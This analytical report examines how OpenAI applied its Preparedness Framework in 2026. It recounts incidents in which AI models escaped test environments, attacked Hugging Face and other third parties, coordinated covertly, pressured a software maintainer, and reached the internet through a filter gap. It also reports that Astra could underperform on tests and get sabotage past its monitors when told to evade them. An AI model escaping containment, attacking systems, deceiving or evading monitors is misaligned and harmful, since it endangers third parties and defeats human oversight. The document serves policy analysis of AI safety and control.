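OpenAI had not rated any of these models Critical. On 7 August it said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models High. It gave no separate rating for Internal Model 1, but on 1 September it said Astra was the first model it was designating Critical. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Some outside experts thought the July models had already reached the Critical level. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes Nathan Calvin, who thought the internal model looked "awfully like" a Critical one under the framework. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed but identified a possible defence. One definition of Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this case may not have included the most severe.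 The other definition requires a new kind of attack on a hardened target, so OpenAI could also dispute whether Hugging Face was hardened enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating.

If OpenAI rated the models correctly, a model can escape its test environment and attack another company without reaching the level at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI stopped some work, but the halt clause did not require it to. If the critics are right, the clause should have applied, but OpenAI had not made the finding that would trigger it.

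The models broke out during a test of the abilities that determine the rating, so correcting the rating would not have solved the problem. A rule that takes effect only once the test result is known cannot make the test safe, and it cannot cover the training beforehand, when agents had already begun to evade their restrictions. Safeguards for training and testing therefore have to depend on a forecast of the model's abilities or on a lower threshold.

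OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before a model rated High for cyber capability is used at large scale inside the company. In February, critics complained that OpenAI had skipped these safeguards for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and said that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI could not give that answer for models that pursued a goal for days, although it could still argue that a test is not large-scale use.

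OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, an important safeguard, but it did not run them on these tests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes chief scientist Jakub Pachocki as saying that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The monitors covered many of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs, but the company acknowledged in August that they had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

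For these tests, OpenAI had also switched off protections that its customers' models have. When it later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's production instructions and supporting software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. For this danger, the released product was safer than the same model in the laboratory. That is a strong reason to require containment and monitoring during development at High, but a weaker reason to halt all training at that level, since better containment might have been enough.

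### Similar incidents at other developers

Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that someone had given them internet access by mistake, so they did not have to break out. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and reported no resulting harm. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

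In August, Meta disclosed that a model still in development had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company set up the test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lieu. A day before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused a different pre-release model, which had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

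Several of these incidents began with a human mistake that a careful company could avoid fairly easily. But an open internet connection only made the attacks possible. The models attacked real systems without being asked to, and disconnecting them from the internet does not correct that tendency.

### How much internal use speeds up research

Runaway self-improvement could also begin before release. The evidence for it is more mixed, partly because each company measures something different.

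Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The rise over six months is more worrying than the level, which does not directly measure speed. If the 26 per cent took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the same research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude probably also speeds up work that humans lead, so the real gain could be larger, but the estimate alone does not show the doubling that Anthropic uses as a threshold.

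OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours. This was up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that serves models. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so the rate might be lower for the rest of their work. Somebody also had to check which attempts had failed.

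Google DeepMind looked at the pace of progress, the most relevant measure here, and in October reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The pace may have changed since October, or he may have been using the term loosely. His remark is weaker evidence than a measurement, but he can see the newest results.

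The figures show that AI does a fast-growing share of the research, but not that the companies have lost control of progress. AI's larger role makes misalignment before release more serious, because a model that leads a quarter of a company's research has far more opportunities to do damage than one that is only being tested.

### Small harms and better containment

A defender of the present rules can reply that the harm in all these cases was small and that the companies learned from it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI has since strengthened its containment, and its newer model, Astra, behaves better. In OpenAI's tests, a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving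 a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none.

The reply is right that the attack did little damage, but it underestimates the danger. The agents had the equivalent of administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, and the damage was small mainly because they were only trying to get the answers to a test. OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening, and Hugging Face's defenders stopped it. A model trying to cause damage could have done much more with the same access.

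The improvements are real, but there is limited evidence that they will work next time. OpenAI had already rebuilt the shared server once, and the agents were soon communicating again. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved its monitoring with hindsight, so this result is a poor guide to how well the monitors would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. That is also a forecast, and one incident is not enough to predict how bad the next will be.

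These cases show that a model can pose a real danger before release, even below the Critical level. They do not show that unreleased models are more dangerous than released ones, which far more people can misuse.

### What would show that the danger is minor or large

The danger would look minor if models became much more capable while serious attempts to escape became rarer. That evidence would be convincing only if monitoring covered every training run and test, outside teams tried and failed to get past the containment, and developers caught the remaining attempts before they reached anyone else. A lack of reports would prove little by itself, because OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for weeks before the company understood what they were doing.

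A breach under the new safeguards would be strong evidence that the danger is large, especially if the model had done well in alignment tests. Irreversible damage would be too. METR's warnings about weight theft and secret misuse by employees are still forecasts, because neither played a part in the incidents of 2026.

To track the danger from self-improvement, companies would need to report how long they take to achieve comparable gains in capability, using a measure they chose in advance. If that time halved while the staff's ability to test and monitor new models stayed the same, the danger would be growing even if no model had escaped containment.

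## OpenAI's Astra: what happened when a model crossed the higher threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for the first time, to a model called Astra. OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first warning. It paused part of its work on Astra in that time, but it never carried out the general halt that its framework describes for a Critical model.

### From warning to release

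In the first week of August, OpenAI's tests showed that Astra was much better than earlier models at coding and cybersecurity. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capability. It paused only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the weights. Earlier that week, OpenAI staff had told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

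On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run. Many Astra workloads were also waiting to move to more secure computing environments. OpenAI wrote that this work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI also added a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent overhead, so a workload that keeps 1,000 chips busy running models would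 need roughly 200 more. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not only in training and tests.

OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. It was therefore already training a successor when it confirmed on 1 September that the current model had crossed the Critical threshold. It released the current model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra.

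At launch, customers could use Astra for defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers had access to the model's advanced abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to vetted defenders through its Daybreak programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

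### What the threshold stopped, and what the break-in stopped

OpenAI had two reasons to restrict its research that summer: the break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's possible Critical rating. It discussed them together in August, but mostly separately in its later accounts.

| Restriction | Main reason | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face incident | Over by 18 August |
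| Pause on Astra work that did not meet the new controls | The possible Critical rating | Until each workload met the controls |
| Monitoring of all Astra use with tools | The possible Critical rating | Still in place at release |
| Hold on the largest training run | Both | Until 28 August |

On 1 September OpenAI wrote that the two-week pause followed the incident and gave the company time to harden its training infrastructure. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had no part in the attack. OpenAI does not give the exact dates. If the pause began around 21 July, when the company traced the attack to its own models, it ended before OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, supports this order. It describes strict controls introduced after the incident and more added "soon after",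 when OpenAI realised what Astra might be able to do.

The most visible stop of the summer happened because OpenAI's models had attacked another company, and it might have happened without any capability threshold. The threshold led OpenAI to suspend inadequately protected work and probably lengthened the hold on the largest run. The framework therefore had a real effect, but a smaller one than the headlines about a pause suggested.

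### The evidence for the rating

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can develop working attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

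The Critical definition is also not about known flaws. Better evidence comes from expert-led assessments, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into complete attacks.

Even this does not quite match the definition's wording. OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not the "many" critical systems the definition requires, but it read the definition broadly and accepted the stricter requirements that followed.

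### The evidence for the safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against two kinds of harm: attackers using Astra, and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

The main published measure of Astra's resistance to attackers is its refusal rate in tests with jailbreaks for cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 per cent. But attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with five attempts would get past Astra's refusals at least once in 36 per cent of cases (1 − 0.915⁵), compared with 93 per cent for Sol.

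The comparison may also overstate Astra's advantage over earlier models. According to the system card, OpenAI generated its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat those models, so they were bound to do badly on it. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar tricks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training. In addition to Astra's refusals, classifiers check what users ask for, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. This is fairly good evidence for a released product, particularly since most customers could not use the strongest abilities.

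The evidence about Astra's behaviour is harder to interpret. In the test based on the July break-in, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while Sol did so in 56 per cent of cases. In another test, an automatic reviewer refused the model permission to do something, and OpenAI checked whether it then looked for a safe alternative or tried to get around the refusal. Astra never tried to get around it.

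A score of zero is only limited evidence that a model behaves well. A model that misbehaves 3 per cent of the time would still pass all of 100 tests about once in 20 attempts (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work, Astra received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, but still about half as many. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

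OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. The most worrying result is that this works less well for Astra than for Sol, as OpenAI concedes in its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got certain kinds of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

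OpenAI points out that Astra did this mostly under instruction and that it breaks fewer rules than Sol overall. That reply is fair if the alignment tests are sound, but a model that can underperform undetected can also mislead the people who run them. Monitoring was meant to be the second defence if alignment failed, and Astra weakened it just as its cyber abilities made a failure more dangerous.

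### The framework, clause by clause

| What the framework asks for | What OpenAI did | Did OpenAI comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguards for a model that it expects to reach Critical | Introduced stricter controls and monitoring 25 days before confirming the rating | Yes |
| A halt to development at Critical | Paused some work before confirming the rating; announced no general halt afterwards | Only if it had already specified the safeguards |
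| Safeguards and security controls specified to a Critical standard | Defined stronger security requirements by 18 August; published its general aims for Critical models on 1 September | Arguably |
| Risk sufficiently minimised during development | Tightened its controls, but a research model reached the internet on 20 September | Doubtful |
| Risk sufficiently minimised before release | Published test results and restricted the strongest abilities | Plausibly, in OpenAI's own judgement |
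| An updated framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation) | Had not published one when it confirmed the rating | No |

When the halt clause took effect depends on when Astra "reached" Critical. If that happened only when OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, the clause did not apply when the large run restarted on 28 August. If it happened when Astra acquired the abilities, the clause applied from early August at the latest, and OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had specified the safeguards. The first reading suits developers, who could finish a training run while still deciding on the rating. OpenAI instead acted while it only suspected that Astra was Critical, though it did not halt all development.

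The best argument that OpenAI had specified a Critical standard before it restarted the run rests on the post of 18 August, which describes stronger isolation for code that models write, barriers between research computers and the internet, continuous security testing and the new monitoring. OpenAI also applied its strictest level of security to work involving Astra. The clause requires OpenAI only to specify safeguards, so this may be enough.

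The case for a no is that OpenAI never said these measures were its Critical standard or defined what would meet one. On 1 September it wrote that safeguards must "robustly prevent" misuse and "rapidly detect and contain" misaligned actions, but a developer could claim to have met these aims with almost any set of protections. OpenAI's description of the condition for restarting the large run also changed. In August, before the restart, it wanted more evidence of alignment. In September, after the restart, it reported that it had put new safety and security requirements in place. It may well have gathered the evidence too, but an outsider can't check whether the run restarted because the original condition had been met.

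The clause is ambiguous about whether it also covers successor models, but OpenAI acted as if it did when it held back training runs for future versions of Astra. It has not committed to doing so again.

The clearest failure is that OpenAI did not update its framework in time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI regarded the original framework as obsolete for models that can hack by themselves. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI cleared Astra for release under the original version.

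OpenAI does not seem to have published a new Preparedness Framework since. On 28 September it was still working on a framework for safety cases in training. Its *Safety* page lists nine announcements between 7 October and 9 November, none of them a new Preparedness Framework. The rules that followed on 18 November came out as a separate document.

It is also unclear who made the decisions. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September mention neither a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group nor a review by the board's safety committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), which follows the nonprofit's control over OpenAI, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. The same account describes the committee as able to halt model releases but does not mention a power to halt training.

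### OpenAI's case and the doubts about it

OpenAI says Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It bases this on better refusals, restricted access, better alignment and monitoring that can stop a task. The company also retrospectively tested the protections on its July products, which were weaker than Astra's, and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

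This argument is good for release but much weaker for development, because researchers had switched those protections off for a test of the July models inside the company. Amelia Glaese, a research executive at OpenAI, told reporters that the requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see". That is sensible, but it leaves OpenAI to assess the risk and decide what the assessment requires.

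The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* raised this objection in August, arguing that the real test was whether OpenAI's caution would survive commercial pressure with no outside referee. Axios pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but neither was stopping. Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, but it delayed one of its own training runs three months later.

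The critics are right about who judges OpenAI's safeguards, but they were too pessimistic if they expected the company to make no sacrifice, since it held back its largest run. The next training runs showed within weeks whether the safeguards for training were good enough.

### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training reached the internet. OpenAI had given it a search task and an offline copy of the web. The model found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a computer can look up, and used it to send its question to a public chatbot.

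TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert went off within 15 minutes and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI responded much faster than in July, when it took days to notice an attack, but the alert was of limited use while the run continued.

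OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Without that assumption, OpenAI could no longer argue that the training was safe, so it stopped until it could repair the argument. This is how a safety case ought to work. A failed safety case is also a better trigger for a halt than a capability rating, because it responds to a failure of the protections at any capability level.

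OpenAI's incident report gives the escape of 20 September as the reason for the pause, but many readers connected the pause with other news. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that, hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on American government websites over the summer. That disclosure may have made the company more willing to act.

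OpenAI decided to resume training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system with further simulated attacks. It chose not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned to start a new run with better alignment. OpenAI says the pause ended on 1 October. According to its later account of the rebuilt training environment, it had its strongest models attack the barriers, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. These findings make it harder to believe that the controls in place in late August had sufficiently minimised the risk of training. They do not prove a breach of the framework, because OpenAI had not announced that the escaped model was Critical.

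### A shelved model and new rules

While the pause was still in force, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. For a few days, OpenAI had stopped both the release of its next flagship and the training of its strongest models, although the existing Astra stayed on sale.

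Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of Oxford University added that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and wanted developers to slow deployment while continuing research to understand the risks. That is the case for separating the two decisions, but GPT-6.1 Astra is an awkward example because a model that oversteps its instructions endangers both its customers and the company that runs it. The research would therefore need strong containment.

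OpenAI kept selling new models. It published a system card for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

On 18 November OpenAI published its three-stage rules, which require reviews before staff use and before release. Two of the measures respond directly to the events of September. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also use its central 35-second stop. It adopted safety cases too, though in September it had called them an aspiration and acknowledged that they could not yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

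The new rules partly correct the Preparedness Framework's main weakness, which was that it required little during training until a model was Critical. Containment now applies to all frontier training, and staff cannot use a new model until it has passed a review. But OpenAI still conducts the reviews itself, and the framework still lacks a Critical standard.

By 1 December, OpenAI wanted the first of its proposed industry-wide checks to cover how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. Astra would have been hard to judge under such a check, because OpenAI released it while admitting that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

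### Principle or convenience at each step

The table sets each step in the Astra case against what the principle and convenience explanations predict.

| Step | Which explanation fits better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning on 7 August | Principle | OpenAI acted before it was sure and read the threshold broadly |
| Two-week pause | Either | It was costly, but a public scandal also gave OpenAI a business reason |
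| Hold on the largest run | Principle | The run was among the company's most valuable work |
| Restart on 28 August | Either | OpenAI cited new safeguards, but the restart came six days before the launch |
| Release without an updated framework | Convenience | A finished product did not wait for the missing standard |
| Disclosure that Astra is harder to monitor | Principle | The admission counted against OpenAI's own product |
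| September pause | Principle | OpenAI stated its conditions first and abandoned the escaped model's run |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Principle, weakly | It cost sales, but the convenience argument also allows for strict limits on release |
| November rules | Principle, mostly | They tightened the conditions on training, but OpenAI still judges its own compliance |

The August restart cannot settle the dispute, because the safeguards and the product were ready in the same week. The restart on 1 October is more informative. OpenAI had just shelved the model it meant to sell that month, so a product launch does not explain the date. Competition might explain it, since Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before and a company worried about its lead would have wanted to resume training. Eleven days is a short time to find and close the holes in a system that had already failed twice,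 and only OpenAI knows how much of the testing it had finished when it restarted.
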